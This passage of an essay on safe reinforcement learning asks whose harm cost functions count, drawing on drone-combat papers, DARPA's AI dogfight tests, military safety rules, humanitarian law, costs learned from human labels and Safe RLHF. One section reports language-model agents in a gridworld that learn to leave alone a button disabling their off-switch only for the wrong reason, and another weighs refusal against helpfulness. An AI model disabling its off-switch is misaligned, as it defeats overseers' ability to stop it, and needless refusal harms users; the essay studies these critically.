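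With a budget of zero, the agent became passive, won less often and drew many of its fights. Lu and Chen chose a budget of 0.2 for the later stages because it gave a satisfactory win rate and the best exchange rate (enemy losses relative to one's own). They therefore set the threshold by combat performance, not by judging how many crashes are acceptable. That is reasonable for pilotless aircraft, whose owner can decide how many to lose, but it would be appalling for aircraft with people on board.

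The budget is also looser than it looks if the cost is discounted as in the paper's general definition. Each step lasts a fifth of a second and the discount factor is 0.998, so a crash five minutes into a fight would have a cost of only 0.05.

The cost covers a single event. The opponent appears only in the reward, and bystanders appear in neither the reward nor the cost. Lu and Chen describe the fight as a zero-sum game, and during self-play the agent earns rewards for damage and health. The paper's dual-use statement describes the fights as abstract benchmarks that involve no weapon systems or defence applications, although its abstract begins with the challenge of autonomy in air combat.

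In *MSMAR-RL* (Zhao, Zhao and Li, 2025), a drone's goal is to get close to an opposing drone without coming too close to any obstacle. One learned policy chases the opponent and another steers away from danger. A trained estimator predicts danger several steps ahead and switches to the second policy when the first is leading toward it. The look-ahead matters because a fast aircraft can't turn sharply at the last moment.

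The underlying theory uses a failure set, which the drone must never enter, and a target set, which it must reach. Obstacles define the failure set, and the opponent defines the target set. The table compares the method with three simpler ones. The safety rate concerns only obstacles.

| Method | Caught the opponent | Safety rate |
|---|---|---|
| Chase only | 62% | 86% |
| Penalty for obstacles in the reward | 0% | 100% |
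| Lagrangian method | 48% | 98% |
| Chase and recovery policies | 62% | 99% |

The combined method kept all of the chasing ability and avoided most of the danger. But Zhao and colleagues describe its performance as "zero-constraint-violation", although only 81% of its games were free of danger. The published percentages all fit a test of 21 games, which would mean that four had at least one dangerous moment.

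They add that the work is strictly for civilian uses, such as intercepting unauthorised drones in no-fly zones. But a civilian purpose doesn't change whose harm the cost function counts. The function discourages the drone from flying into obstacles, some of which represent buildings, but not from catching its opponent above a crowded street, where either drone could fall on someone.

### A pursuer that must not lose its target

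The effect of pursuit on civilians is clearest in *TRUST-UP*, a method for drones that follow other drones over cities. Deng, Lyu and colleagues observe that people don't feel safe just because a drone misses them; one that swerves past a pedestrian at the last second can still frighten her. They argue that drones should keep a larger "trust radius" around people than around objects, and criticise earlier methods for using the same distance for everything.

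Their safety filter is a shield that replaces any action that would break a limit with the closest permitted one. Pursuer $i$, at position $x_i$, has to satisfy three conditions:

$$\|x_i - p_k\| \ge r_i \;\text{ for every } k, \qquad \|x_i - q_i\| \le R_i, \qquad \|u_i\| \le \kappa$$

Here $p_k$ is the position of any other drone or obstacle, $q_i$ is the position of the target and $u_i$ is the control input. The pursuer must avoid collisions, keep its target within sensing range and keep its control input within a limit.

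All three count as safety, but they protect different things. Keeping the target in range protects the mission, since losing sight of it endangers nobody. The control limit keeps the pursuer's flight smooth and within what its motors can do, and it loosens when the target takes evasive action so that the pursuer can keep up. The collision limit covers the target as well as the obstacles, so the target has some protection, unlike the opponent in a dogfight. This may be only because hitting the target would also wreck the pursuer.

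The formula does not give people the larger radius, because the distance $r_i$ depends on which drone is pursuing and not on what it is approaching. The drone therefore keeps the same distance from a pedestrian as from a lamp post. A designer could fix this by giving each kind of neighbour its own radius, or could make $r_i$ large enough for people and keep that distance from lamp posts too.

The simulations contain two pursuers, two targets and two spherical obstacles, with no people. In one test, the filter kept the pursuers 0.516 units apart, just above the limit of 0.5. With the learned policy alone, they came within 0.282 units of each other, hit an obstacle and lost their targets. These tests show that the filter helps avoid collisions, but they provide no evidence about trust.

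The mathematical guarantee also assumes that some control command always satisfies every limit. If the target flies low through a crowd, the pursuer may have to choose between losing the target and passing too close to someone. Deng and colleagues exclude this case by assumption, although it is when people on the ground most need protection. Ranking the collision limit above the sensing limit would make the pursuer keep its distance from people even if it lost the target.

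### Practice against a colleague

The best-known real flights in this area come from the Air Combat Evolution (ACE) programme of DARPA, the US defence research agency. According to DARPA (2023), the programme began in 2019 to develop trusted autonomy for air combat, with dogfighting as the test problem. In August 2020, the winner of a competition between AI agents beat an experienced F-16 pilot in a simulator.

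In September 2023, an AI agent flew the X-62A, an F-16 modified for this kind of test, against an F-16 flown by a human pilot. DARPA's *ACE Program Achieves World First for AI in Aerospace* (2024) describes the tests as the first of their kind in the air. Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that the AI had taught itself to dogfight in "billions" of simulations, under a range of rules of engagement. Officials declined to say who won because the outcome was classified.

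They were much more open about safety. The programme's manager, Ryan Hefron, told reporters that the purpose was to find a way to safely test AI agents in air combat (Defense One, 2024). Two pilots stayed on board the X-62A as a precaution. An account from Edwards Air Force Base says the teams began with defensive manoeuvres and changed over 100,000 lines of flight-critical software across 21 test flights. They also encoded safety algorithms for the AI, and Breaking Defense quotes a DARPA video as saying that the aircraft never violated human norms for safe flight. Flying's *DARPA Achieves Major Breakthrough with AI-Controlled Aircraft* calls the AI's operation "safe and ethical" and says it adhered to all training rules.

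Air forces write training rules so that everyone gets home from a practice fight, including the opponent, who is a colleague. The human pilot was therefore both a target in the exercise and a protected party under the rules. If the AI kept to every rule, as these accounts say, it could pursue an opponent while respecting limits that protected him. Any weapon that had to spare a surrendering pilot would need the same ability.

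The programme's evidence of ethical behaviour, at least in the public accounts, is that the AI followed flight rules. In a war, however, the rules that protect the opponent would no longer apply, while most of those that protect the AI's own aircraft would. A perfect record under training rules is therefore weak evidence of how the AI would treat an enemy. Training rules are also easier to follow than a duty to accept surrender, because an aircraft can measure its height and its distance from another aircraft but would have to infer that the other pilot has stopped fighting.

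More recent tests on the same aircraft evaluated a safety filter called Guardrails, which involves no reinforcement learning but could supervise a learned policy. Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, give the filter a model of the aircraft, a set of limits and a backup manoeuvre, such as returning to level flight. The filter repeatedly predicts the path the aircraft would follow if it began the backup manoeuvre immediately. When that path stays well within the limits, the pilot's commands pass through unchanged. As the margin shrinks, the filter blends in more of the backup manoeuvre, until at the limit the manoeuvre fully replaces the pilot's commands.

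Over five flights and 14 test scenarios, a human pilot deliberately tried to break limits on acceleration, altitude and location, and the filter stopped every attempt. The acceleration limit protects the airframe and a pilot who might otherwise black out. The lower altitude limit protects the crew, the aircraft and anyone underneath. The location limit can protect people outside the permitted airspace. The filter has no term for an opponent, so it would work the same way whatever the pilot intended to do to one.

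The table summarises where each party appears.

| Work | Reward or task | Cost, constraint or safety rule | Nowhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fu and Yang | The drone's survival and mission, with the enemy as a danger | None | Harm to the enemy or to bystanders |
| Lu and Chen | Defeating the opponent | Accidental loss of the agent's own aircraft | Bystanders, or an opponent who surrenders |
| Zhao and colleagues | Catching the opponent | The drone's own collisions with obstacles | Harm to the opponent or to people below |
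| Deng and colleagues | Staying close to the target | The drone, its view of the target and collisions with the target | People, in the simulations |
| Air Combat Evolution | Winning a practice fight | Both aircraft and their crews | An enemy who surrenders, in the public accounts |
| Singletary and colleagues | Whatever the pilot chooses | Aircraft, crew and, indirectly, people outside the limits | The opponent |

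These six examples show that published work can use the word "safe" without any term for an enemy's or a bystander's injuries, but they can't show how often it does so. The review by Villalobos-Arias and colleagues is more systematic, but only a few of its risk factors had adversaries as their main target. Military laboratories may also have unpublished systems with very different cost functions.

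### Accidents, mistakes and unlawful attacks

Official definitions divide the subject in a similar way. MIL-STD-882E, the US military's standard for system safety, covers mishaps, which it defines as events that result in unintentional death, injury, occupational illness, damage to equipment or property, or damage to the environment.

The standard puts deaths and money on one severity scale. Its highest category, "catastrophic", covers a mishap that could cause a death or a loss of at least $10 million. An expensive drone that crashes in an empty desert can therefore fall into the same category as an accident that kills a mechanic, or one that kills a hundred people. The categories help determine how senior an official must be to accept a risk. It makes sense to send both kinds of risk to someone senior, and doing so doesn't imply that the military values a life at $10 million. But the categories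 would make a poor cost function, because an agent that counted one unit for each catastrophic event would be as willing to cause a death as to lose an expensive drone.

The word "unintentional" excludes deliberate harm to an enemy. If a crew fires a missile at an enemy pilot and kills him, his death does not count as a mishap, even if the crew knew he had already surrendered.

Directive 3000.09, the Defense Department's policy on autonomy in weapon systems, comes closer to protecting other people. The directive, reissued in January 2023, requires designers to reduce the probability and consequences of failures that could lead to an unintended engagement. An unintended engagement is the use of force against people or objects that commanders or operators did not intend to target. The term also includes collateral damage beyond what the law of war, the rules of engagement and the commander's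 intent allow.

Under this definition, whether the choice of target counts as harm depends on what the commander wanted. If a commander deliberately orders an attack on a prisoner and the weapon carries it out as ordered, the engagement is not unintended. The directive covers that case separately by requiring people who authorise, direct or operate such weapons to obey the law of war.

International humanitarian law, another name for the law of war, starts from the people at risk. Its main rules on attacks are in the first Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions, from 1977. The United States has not ratified the protocol, but it accepts many of the same principles. Three of them matter most here:

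- Distinction requires the parties to a conflict to distinguish civilians from combatants and to direct attacks only at military objectives.
- Proportionality forbids an attack if the civilian harm expected from it would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated.
- The protection of people out of combat forbids attacks on anyone who has clearly surrendered, is in the enemy's power or is too badly wounded to defend himself, as long as he commits no hostile act and does not try to escape. A separate article protects a pilot who parachutes from an aircraft in distress.

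The three approaches disagree about many of the same events:

| Event | Mishap? | Unintended engagement? | Humanitarian law |
|---|---|---|---|
| A drone crashes during a test, hurting nobody | Yes | No | Does not apply |
| An attack kills the enemy pilot it was meant to kill | No | No | Generally lawful |
| A faulty sensor directs an attack at a school bus | Yes | Yes | Depends on what the attackers should have known and done |
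| An attack kills two civilians, as the commander expected | Unclear | No, if within the law, the rules and the commander's intent | Lawful only if not excessive and if the attackers took precautions |
| A commander orders the killing of a pilot who has surrendered | No | No | Forbidden |

A system could have a perfect record under either American definition and still take part in the crime in the last row. The standard doesn't count that crime because its purpose is to prevent accidents, so a low mishap rate is not evidence of lawful conduct.

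The rule on surrender would also be awkward to write as a penalty. Suppose an agent earns 1 point for hitting a fighting opponent and loses 4 for hitting one who has surrendered. If $q$ is the probability that he has surrendered, the agent gains on average by attacking whenever $1 - q > 4q$, or when $q$ is below 20%. A Lagrangian method would adjust the penalty until the average number of surrendered people the agent hit matched the threshold. The law doesn't allow a set number of such hits, though it tolerates some honest mistakes, because it protects a person whom the attacker recognises, or in the circumstances should recognise, as out of combat. Applying that standard means judging whether an attacker behaved reasonably in a particular case, which a long-run average cannot show.

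### A limit on civilian deaths as a threshold

Military planners estimate how many civilians an attack is likely to kill, and commanders may set a limit on that estimate. This limit, which US forces have called a non-combatant casualty cut-off value, closely resembles a threshold in a constrained Markov decision process.

The resemblance is real because the limit caps the expected harm to one named party and is separate from the measure of military success. Someone has to choose the limit. Like the delivery robot's budget for contacts, any limit that ever prevents an attack implies a rate of exchange, in this case the military gain for each additional expected death, though commanders may dislike seeing that number written down.

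The analogy fails first because a constrained Markov decision process usually caps the total harm over a run, while humanitarian law judges each attack separately. With a limit of two expected deaths for each attack, a planner would stop any attack with an estimate above two. With a cap of 20 over ten attacks, it could allow one attack with an estimate of 20 if the other nine had estimates of zero. Under humanitarian law, nine careful attacks do not excuse an excessive one. A designer can avoid this problem by applying the limit at every step instead of to the total.

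Proportionality is harder to capture, because the harm it permits depends on the military advantage. Two expected deaths might be lawful in an attack that stops the shelling of a town and excessive in one that destroys a single lorry. A fixed threshold treats both attacks alike. The designer could instead require

$$D(s,a) \le k\,A(s,a)$$

where $D$ is the expected number of civilian deaths and $A$ is the expected military advantage. But the law supplies no unit for $A$ and no value for $k$. Anyone who chose them would be replacing a commander's judgement about one situation with a rate fixed in advance for all of them.

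The law also requires attackers to take feasible precautions to minimise civilian harm, even when the harm would not be excessive. If two plans offered the same advantage, but one was expected to kill 0.1 civilians and the other 1.5, a limit of two would permit both. An agent trained under that limit would take whichever plan earned more reward, so it might choose the deadlier one because it was a minute faster. Designers could reduce this weakness by telling the agent to minimise expected deaths among plans of similar advantage. The delivery robot's budget for contacts has the same weakness.

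A budget also doesn't account for why someone died. Humanitarian law forbids attacks directed at civilians, however few would die, and tolerates some civilian deaths only as a side effect of attacking something else. If a civilian's death helped the mission, an agent with some of its budget left could learn to bring it about, at the same cost as an accidental death.

In practice, the limit may only determine who has to approve the harm. Michael Gordon reported in The New York Times in July 2003 that US air commanders in Iraq needed the defence secretary's approval for any strike likely to kill more than 30 civilians. They proposed more than 50 such strikes and received approval for all of them. A designer could imitate this by giving the agent an action that hands the decision to a person. The constraint would then cover only what the agent did on its own authority, and the total number of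 deaths would depend on how often the person agreed.

### Who has to spare the enemy

Many engineers would say that a control algorithm's job is only to fly the aircraft, and that law and command govern whom a military force may harm. This view has a lot in its favour. A flight controller has no information about who lives in a building or what destroying it would achieve. Commanders, unlike cost functions, can be tried in court. A cost term for surrender, trained on simulated pilots who always surrender in the same way, might also do harm, because a commander might then trust the machine to recognise real surrenders.

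The argument is convincing for Guardrails. The filter keeps the aircraft inside its limits, and a pilot decides everything else.

That argument is weaker for an agent that learned to fight by earning reward for defeating its opponent, because training has already built into its policy how much the opponent's loss counts relative to other outcomes. A commander can still decide whether to send the aircraft, but once a fight begins, the policy may act faster than anyone can intervene. The protocol requires an attack to be cancelled or suspended if it becomes apparent that the target is protected. If no person can notice in time that a pilot has surrendered, either the machine has to detect the surrender or the commander should not use it where a pilot might surrender.

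Leaving the matter to law also depends on the law being clear, and governments disagree about whether existing rules are enough for autonomous weapons. On 21 November 2026, countries at a UN conference in Geneva agreed to keep discussing new ones. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that they have until 2028 to "elaborate" a possible accord, with no commitment to make it binding, and that a proposal by seven countries to start negotiating a rulebook failed. About 100 countries had wanted binding rules, while the United States, Russia and Israel were among the opponents, according to The News International's *'Killer robots': Nations agree to talks on new rules within two years* (2026). The talks work by consensus, so any one country can block an agreement. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the outcome a significant achievement,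 and campaigners called it watered down. Both descriptions seem fair, since the talks now have a target date but have not yet produced a rule for designers to follow.

Engineers who call a result "safe" should say for whom, even if they are right to leave questions about harming the enemy to commanders and lawyers. If a cost counts only losses on one's own side, lowering it may leave the other side's civilians no better off, and could leave them worse off if it makes commanders more willing to attack. A more specific name is easy to find. Readers can tell roughly what Lu and Chen's "crash-rate budget" limits, and "accidental losses of our own aircraft" would be clearer still. Neither phrase could lead a commander to think that the agent had learned to avoid harming anyone.

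## Who decides what the cost counts

A name like "accidental losses of our own aircraft" shows what a cost counts, but it doesn't add anything the designer left out. Ray and colleagues discuss this weakness in the paper that introduced Safety Gym. Critics of constrained reinforcement learning point out that a designer who might write a bad reward might also write a bad cost. A hand-written cost can omit a harm or accidentally encourage one. On this view, constraints only move the problem of specifying what people want from the reward function to the cost function.

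Ray and colleagues reply that designers don't have to write the cost by hand, because the methods that learn a reward from human judgements can learn a cost too. They also conjecture that a learned cost, such as one for hitting people, will carry over to new tasks better than a learned reward, because a reward for assembling one product is little help in assembling another.

*Learning to be Safe* (2020) was an early test of the conjecture. Its agents learned what was unsafe in some simulated tasks and used that knowledge to restrict their behaviour in modified ones. They had substantially fewer incidents, "such as falling or dropping an object", than agents trained with earlier methods. This shows that a cost can transfer between tasks, but the damage in these incidents is to the robot or whatever it is holding.

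The critics are still right that somebody has to specify what is unsafe. With a learned cost, the engineer hands part of that job to whoever supplies the judgements, so it matters who they are and what they can see.

### Learning a cost from labels

Chirra, Varakantham and Paruchuri (2024), in *Safety through feedback in Constrained RL*, assume that the designer knows the threshold but can't write down the cost. They give the example of a self-driving car, for which it is hard to list every aggressive lane change and risky overtake. Their method repeats these steps:

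1. The agent acts under its current policy, and the software picks out the runs that contain enough unfamiliar states.
2. An evaluator watches each of these runs, then marks each segment of it as unsafe if anything unsafe happened there, and as safe otherwise.
3. The software gives every state in a segment the same label as the segment.
4. A neural network learns from these labels. It assigns a cost of 1 to a state that turns up more often in unsafe segments than in safe ones, and 0 to any other.
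5. A Lagrangian method trains the policy with the learned cost.

Suppose the delivery robot often knocks into people just after it leaves a narrow alley. If the alley appears in 50 unsafe segments and 30 safe ones, the network will treat the alley itself as unsafe. Errors like this make the robot too cautious. In theory the network can't make the opposite error of treating an unsafe state as safe, because an unsafe state never appears in a safe segment. A policy that meets the limit on the learned cost therefore also meets it on the true cost, provided there is enough data and the evaluator never misses an unsafe state.

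In seven of 11 test environments, the method earned roughly 80% or more of the reward of the best agent trained on the true cost. Labeling long segments saves the evaluator work, but in the driving tasks and the tasks with small obstacles, the evaluator had to label every step.

Chirra and colleagues also used the cost learned with one simple robot to train a four-legged robot from scratch on the same two tasks. The four-legged robot earned 74% and 83% of the reward it earned with the true cost, and its average costs were slightly lower. To make the cost transferable, they excluded the robot's own speed and acceleration from the cost's inputs. That works for marked zones on the floor, but how much a collision hurts a person depends on the robot's speed and mass, so a measure of that harm may not transfer as easily as a rule against hitting people.

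Low and Kumar (2025), in *TRACES*, drop the assumption that the designer knows the threshold. The evaluator gives a single label, safe or unsafe, to a whole run or part of one. A model then splits the probability that the run is safe into one factor for each step:

$$P(\text{safe}) = p_0 \times p_1 \times \cdots \times p_{T-1}, \qquad 0 \le p_t \le 1$$

If a step lowers the probability from 0.9 to 0.3, its factor is 1/3, and the algorithm treats the step as costly. A step that leaves the probability unchanged has a factor of 1 and no cost. On all 12 test tasks, the average true cost stayed under a limit of 25, which the algorithm was not given. Rewards were mostly close to those of an algorithm given both the cost and the limit.

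The hidden rule in these tests counted a run as safe until its total cost passed 25. As a result, the learned cost typically peaked around the step where the total reached that limit, with smaller spikes at other costly steps. If each costly step were a collision with a pedestrian, the learned cost would typically be highest for hitting the person who took the total over the limit. A human evaluator would be very unlikely to mark a run with 25 collisions as safe.

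The third method, in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference*, relies on comparisons. The evaluator sees two runs, picks the safer one, and also marks each as safe or unsafe. If $C(\tau)$ is the learned cost of run $\tau$, the model assumes that the evaluator prefers run 1 with probability

$$P(\tau_1 \text{ preferred}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{\,C(\tau_1) - C(\tau_2)}}$$

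and it sets the scale so that a run exactly at the limit has a cost of 0.

A model can rank every run correctly and still misjudge whether a policy's average cost exceeds the limit. Suppose three runs have true costs of 5, 10 and 90, and the limit is 25. Their average is 35, so the policy breaks the limit. A model that learned costs of −2, −1 and 2 would rank the runs correctly and identify the unsafe one, but the policy would pass because the average learned cost, −0.33, is below zero. The method corrects this by pushing the learned cost of unsafe runs further above zero. If the third cost rises to 4, the average becomes 0.33 and the policy fails.

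This method kept the average true cost under the limit on all six Safety-Gymnasium tasks, while a standard comparison model exceeded it on five. The method by Chirra and colleagues also stayed under the limit on all six, but on the Goal task it earned only a quarter as much reward as the new method.

In the robot and driving experiments of all three papers, a script labelled the behaviour instead of a human evaluator, using the benchmark's own cost. This is a sensible first test because researchers can check the learned cost against the right answer. But that answer is a hand-written cost, which is what the critics distrust. If the benchmark's designers attached no cost to a vase, the script won't flag a broken one, and the learned cost will leave it out too. The experiments show that an algorithm can recover a rule from labels, but not that people's labels would fill the gaps in the rule.

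Real people are also less consistent than a script. Chirra and colleagues acknowledge this and recommend experiments with human evaluators. *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints* (2026) partly addresses this by training agents on 40 human demonstrations for each of four Safety-Gymnasium tasks. Its authors knew of no earlier published set of human demonstrations for the benchmark.

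### What the word "unsafe" leaves out

None of these labels records who was in danger. An evaluator marks a segment unsafe whether the delivery robot falls off a kerb or knocks over a child.

*Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (Gallego, 2026) describes agents that can learn to behave well without learning who is at risk. The agents are language models that plan a route through the gridworlds of Leike and colleagues. They get an unexplained warning after each dangerous step, then write rules for their next attempt. After three rounds, Claude Sonnet 4.6 typically got no more warnings in any of five worlds.

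In the off-switch world, the agent gets a warning whenever it steps on the button that disables its off-switch. Leike and colleagues meant the off-switch to protect warehouse workers, but the agent can't learn that from the warning. One agent learned the rule "avoid cell B: it is a dangerous hazard. Cell I is safe", where B is the button and I is the square that may halt the agent. This agent behaves correctly for the wrong reason, because the button isn't a hazard to anyone who steps on it. If someone moved the button to another square, an agent with this rule would have no reason to leave the off-switch alone.

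Gallego defends such signals on the grounds that flagging a danger is easier than explaining it. A reviewer may notice that something went wrong when the robot pushed a box but be unable to say which directions are dangerous. This is an advantage over hand-written costs, but the signals cover only what the reviewer can notice. The man who stepped into a doorway to let the delivery robot pass missed his bus a minute later, and a recording that ended once the robot had gone by would look safe to a reviewer.

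If evaluators also recorded who was endangered and roughly how badly, designers could learn a separate cost for each party and give each its own budget. Recording this takes extra time, but much less than watching the run.

### Fourteen kinds of harm, one label

Developers have used human judgements most in language models. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare a model's answers, a second model learns to predict their preferences, and those predictions become the reward. In *Safe RLHF*, Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) combined this method with a constraint, as far as they knew for the first time. They noticed that annotators had trouble when an answer was helpful but harmful, such as a thorough reply to someone who wants to become a serial killer, so they asked annotators about helpfulness and harm separately.

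Annotators first marked each answer as safe or unsafe. An answer was safe only if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories of harm that the researchers had defined. Annotators then ranked pairs of answers twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. From these judgements, the researchers trained a reward model $R$ and a cost model $C$, which is positive for harmful answers and negative for harmless ones. Ideally, every answer would have a cost of at most zero. This is hard to enforce, so they limited the average instead:

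$$\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}[R] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}[C] + d \le 0$$

The developer can raise $d$ to make the limit stricter. With $d = 0$, nine harmless answers with a cost of −1 each can offset one very harmful answer with a cost of 8.

Over three rounds of training, the share of Alpaca-7B's answers that annotators judged harmful fell from 53.08% to 2.45%, and the model also became more helpful. The annotators agreed with one another more often when they judged safety and helpfulness separately (66.5% of the time on safety and 69% on helpfulness) than when they gave a single overall preference (61.7%).

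Even so, annotators disagreed about safety a third of the time. Some of this was probably carelessness, and some may have been because they had different people in mind. The cost model can't separate these two causes. The researchers wrote the categories, and they also decided what counted as a good judgement, because they inspected a tenth of the work and measured its quality by how often they approved of it.

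Later work kept this basic design. *PKU-SafeRLHF* (2024), a follow-up dataset, again has separate preference labels for helpfulness and harmlessness. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) points out that *Safe RLHF* gives no formal guarantee that the trained model meets its cost limit, and aims to provide one. Such a guarantee makes it more certain that the model stays within the limit, but whose harm the cost includes still depends on the labels.

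### The dentist's next patient

Suppose a woman tells a chatbot that her dentist carelessly damaged her jaw, and asks it to write a public review naming him. The chatbot cannot check her story.

| Response | The user | The dentist | His future patients | The developer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Write the review | Gets her warning out | Loses business, unfairly if she is wrong | Can avoid him, rightly if she is right | May face a legal claim |
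| Help her complain to the regulator | Waits months for a result | Can answer the complaint first | Stay at risk in the meantime | Has little to fear |
| Refuse | Gets no help | Faces no accusation | Get no warning | Has nothing to fear except a lost customer |

A cost that protects only the dentist or only the developer favours refusal. If the dentist is careless, a cost that protects his patients favours the review. A rule to "avoid harm to people" doesn't settle which to choose, because the dentist and his next patient are both people, and protecting either one exposes the other. Helping with the complaint seems the best answer whether or not the grievance is serious, since it gives the dentist a hearing and may still protect his patients, but the user and those patients have to wait.

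The scheme in *Safe RLHF* would probably favour refusal. An annotator who thinks the review might defame the dentist should mark it unsafe, because a single risk is enough. Dai and colleagues note that a refusal can count as safe even though it is unhelpful, so the reward reflects the user's loss. Neither the reward nor the cost includes the loss to future patients, because they didn't ask the question and the refusal contains nothing that could hurt them.

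The harmlessness label also doesn't show whether a refusal protects an innocent person or spares the developer a lawsuit. Developers may legitimately protect themselves, but they should give that aim its own cost function instead of counting it as harmlessness.

### How often safety research mentions people

*Whose Safety?* (Silva and Oduro, 2026) provides some evidence on whose harm researchers have in mind. It covers 69,290 papers from ten leading conferences on machine learning, language processing and AI ethics between 2020 and 2025. Language models sorted the papers by main focus, using their titles and abstracts. At least one sentence mentioned harm that AI causes to people or social groups in 11% of the 2,182 papers on AI safety and 78% of the 4,226 papers on AI ethics.

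Part of this large gap follows from the study's definitions. Ethics research is defined as work on harms to people and groups, so a high figure for it is expected. Safety research is defined as work on aligning, interpreting or securing highly capable systems against dangers such as misuse and loss of control. Mentioning catastrophic risk alone doesn't count as mentioning harm to people, so a paper on stopping terrorists from building a biological weapon could fall among the 89%. Abstracts are also short, and a paper may discuss the people at risk later. A second language model's labels for social harm matched the first's in 85% of cases, which is decent but leaves room for error.

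More importantly for safe reinforcement learning, the definition wasn't designed for constrained learning. It would exclude most of the work on robots, cars and drones, so the 11% can't serve as an estimate for that work.

Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025), in *AI Safety for Everyone*, used a broader definition of AI safety that includes safe reinforcement learning. They reviewed 383 papers found by November 2023 and mapped which terms appeared together in titles and abstracts. Safe reinforcement learning formed its own cluster, centred on control, convergence and constraint satisfaction. Terms about humans, health and society mostly belonged to a different cluster. This fits the pattern in the benchmarks, but it is weak evidence about whom the methods protect, since a collision-avoidance method can protect pedestrians even if the paper's title and abstract don't mention them.

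In Silva's study, about 94% of the safety papers relied on automated metrics, while only about 1% studied people and 0.8% drew on systems in use. Research that doesn't look at people is likely to miss harms that its own safety measures cause. Several papers that the study classed as ethics found that toxic-language filters and alignment training harmed minority users, especially speakers of African American English. A cost model trained on labels from annotators who mistake a dialect for abuse would have the same fault and still score very well on safety.

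### Asking the people affected

The natural response is to let the people at risk do some of the labelling. For the delivery robot, the labellers would include wheelchair users, blind pedestrians and parents with prams as well as the owner. People at risk know about harms an engineer might never think of. For example, a robot waiting on a dropped kerb blocks the only place where someone in a wheelchair can cross, though it looks harmless to most people.

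Money is an obstacle, though perhaps a smaller one than it seems. The comparison method used 20,000 queries for each task, and its paper calls live human feedback in simulated environments prohibitively expensive. That may be true for researchers who have to repeat many experiments. For a company with one robot to sell, 20,000 queries at a minute each would take 333 hours. This would cost about $2,300 to $3,000 at the $7.02 to $9.09 an hour that the *Safe RLHF* annotators earned. If five groups each answered every query at twice that pay, the total would still be at most about $30,000. Finding the right people, explaining the task to them and repeating the exercise in other cities would add to this.

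Combining the labellers' answers is harder. If one labeller in ten uses a wheelchair and the majority decides, a delivery robot will learn that blocking dropped kerbs is safe. If a single objection is enough, one shopkeeper who objects to robots can stop every delivery. A separate cost for each group avoids both outcomes, but someone still has to choose the groups and set a limit on each group's cost, although participation gives that person much better information.

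Consultation can also become a way to shift blame. A company that invites ten residents to label videos but sets the cost threshold itself gives them little power. The consultation would be more convincing if the residents could see the resulting limits and object to them before the robots arrived.

Some people can't take part in deciding what the cost counts. A toddler can't label a video, and neither can someone who will move to the street next year. Nobody will ask enemy pilots how they would want to surrender. These people need a substitute, such as a parent, a disability organisation, or a body of law like the rules that protect pilots who have bailed out. Parents and organisations have interests of their own, and a parent who wants a parcel quickly may be a poor judge of the risk to other people's children.

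For people such as toddlers, a limit written by hand is often better than a learned one. The pain study behind the contact limits for robot arms tested healthy adults, and it would be unethical to repeat it on toddlers. A designer can instead set a much lower limit for anyone who might be a child and publish it, so that doctors and parents can object if they think it is still too high.

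## What a certificate of safety covers

A limit that protects toddlers is of little use unless the robot keeps to it. Researchers often produce a safety certificate, which is a proof, statistical bound or test result used to show that a policy keeps some cost or state within limits.

A certificate has five parts: a policy, a model of the world, a quantity, a limit and a level of confidence. For the delivery robot, it might state that this policy, in this simulator, keeps the average number of contacts with people to at most one a month, with 95% confidence. The company needs a new certificate if it retrains the policy or sends the robot to a hillier city.

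### A bound on the average

Wachi, Miyaguchi and colleagues (2025), in *A Provable Approach for End-to-End Safe Reinforcement Learning*, offer a certificate of the statistical kind. They first train a policy on recorded runs, so the agent can't do any damage at this stage. The policy takes two targets as inputs, a total reward and a total cost to aim for. It often misses both, so the method has to find out which targets give acceptable results:

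1. It starts with a pair of targets already known to keep the average cost under the limit $b$.
2. It runs the policy with those targets and measures the reward and the cost.
3. From the results so far, it fits a statistical model that estimates the average cost for every other pair and how uncertain each estimate is.
4. It tries a new pair only if even a pessimistic estimate of the cost is under the limit.
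5. When further exploration has little to add, it searches the pairs that pass this test for the one with the highest reward.

The pessimistic estimate adds a safety margin to the expected cost. With 100 candidate pairs and an allowed failure probability $\Delta$ of 5%, the formula gives a margin of 4.0 standard deviations on the first trial and 5.6 on the fiftieth. The margin is this wide because it has to cover a mistake about any pair on any trial. If $\pi_j$ is the policy with the targets used on trial $j$, the theorem is

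$$P\bigl(J_c(\pi_j) \le b \;\text{ for every trial } j\bigr) \ge 1 - \Delta$$

The 95% is the probability that the average cost stays under the limit on every trial, not the share of runs that stay under it. Because the limit applies to the average, a single run can still go far over it.

The theorem also assumes that the first pair is safe, that the cost changes smoothly with the targets, and that measurement errors follow a bell curve. Wachi and colleagues acknowledge that an accurate statistical model isn't always feasible, so a few unsafe deployments may occur. In their main experiment, their method was the only one of seven to keep the average cost under 20 on all nine tasks. In these tasks, simulated robots run, circle or keep to a speed limit, and no people are present.

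### A set the drone cannot leave

A stronger certificate uses forward invariance, meaning that a system that starts in a safe set never leaves it. In *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning*, Rao, Jayanth and colleagues (2026) contrast this with constrained Markov decision processes, which limit only the expected cost. They prove that once training converges, their method gives a policy that stays safe at all times, even under the worst disturbances in the model. The proof is for a finite number of states. In the experiments, which used neural networks on continuous tasks, violations were near zero but not zero.

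*Forward-Invariant Policy Classes for Safe Reinforcement Learning in Multicopter Control* (Tsai, Zahed and colleagues, 2026) applies forward invariance to a simulated drone with four rotors. Every tenth of a second, the agent picks one of 81 ready-made controllers instead of controlling the motors directly. The controllers differ in how sharply they correct errors. The state $z$ consists of 14 numbers. Twelve are the drone's errors, relative to a planned path, in position, velocity, acceleration and rate of change of acceleration along each of three axes. The other two are its heading and how fast it is turning.

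The proof combines these numbers into one, $V(z) = z^\top P z$, where $P$ is a fixed matrix. $V$ works like height inside a bowl, with the drone at the bottom when all its errors are zero. For each of the 81 controllers, the rate of change of $V$ satisfies

$$\dot V \le -\alpha\,\|z\|^2 + \beta\,\bar r^{\,2}$$

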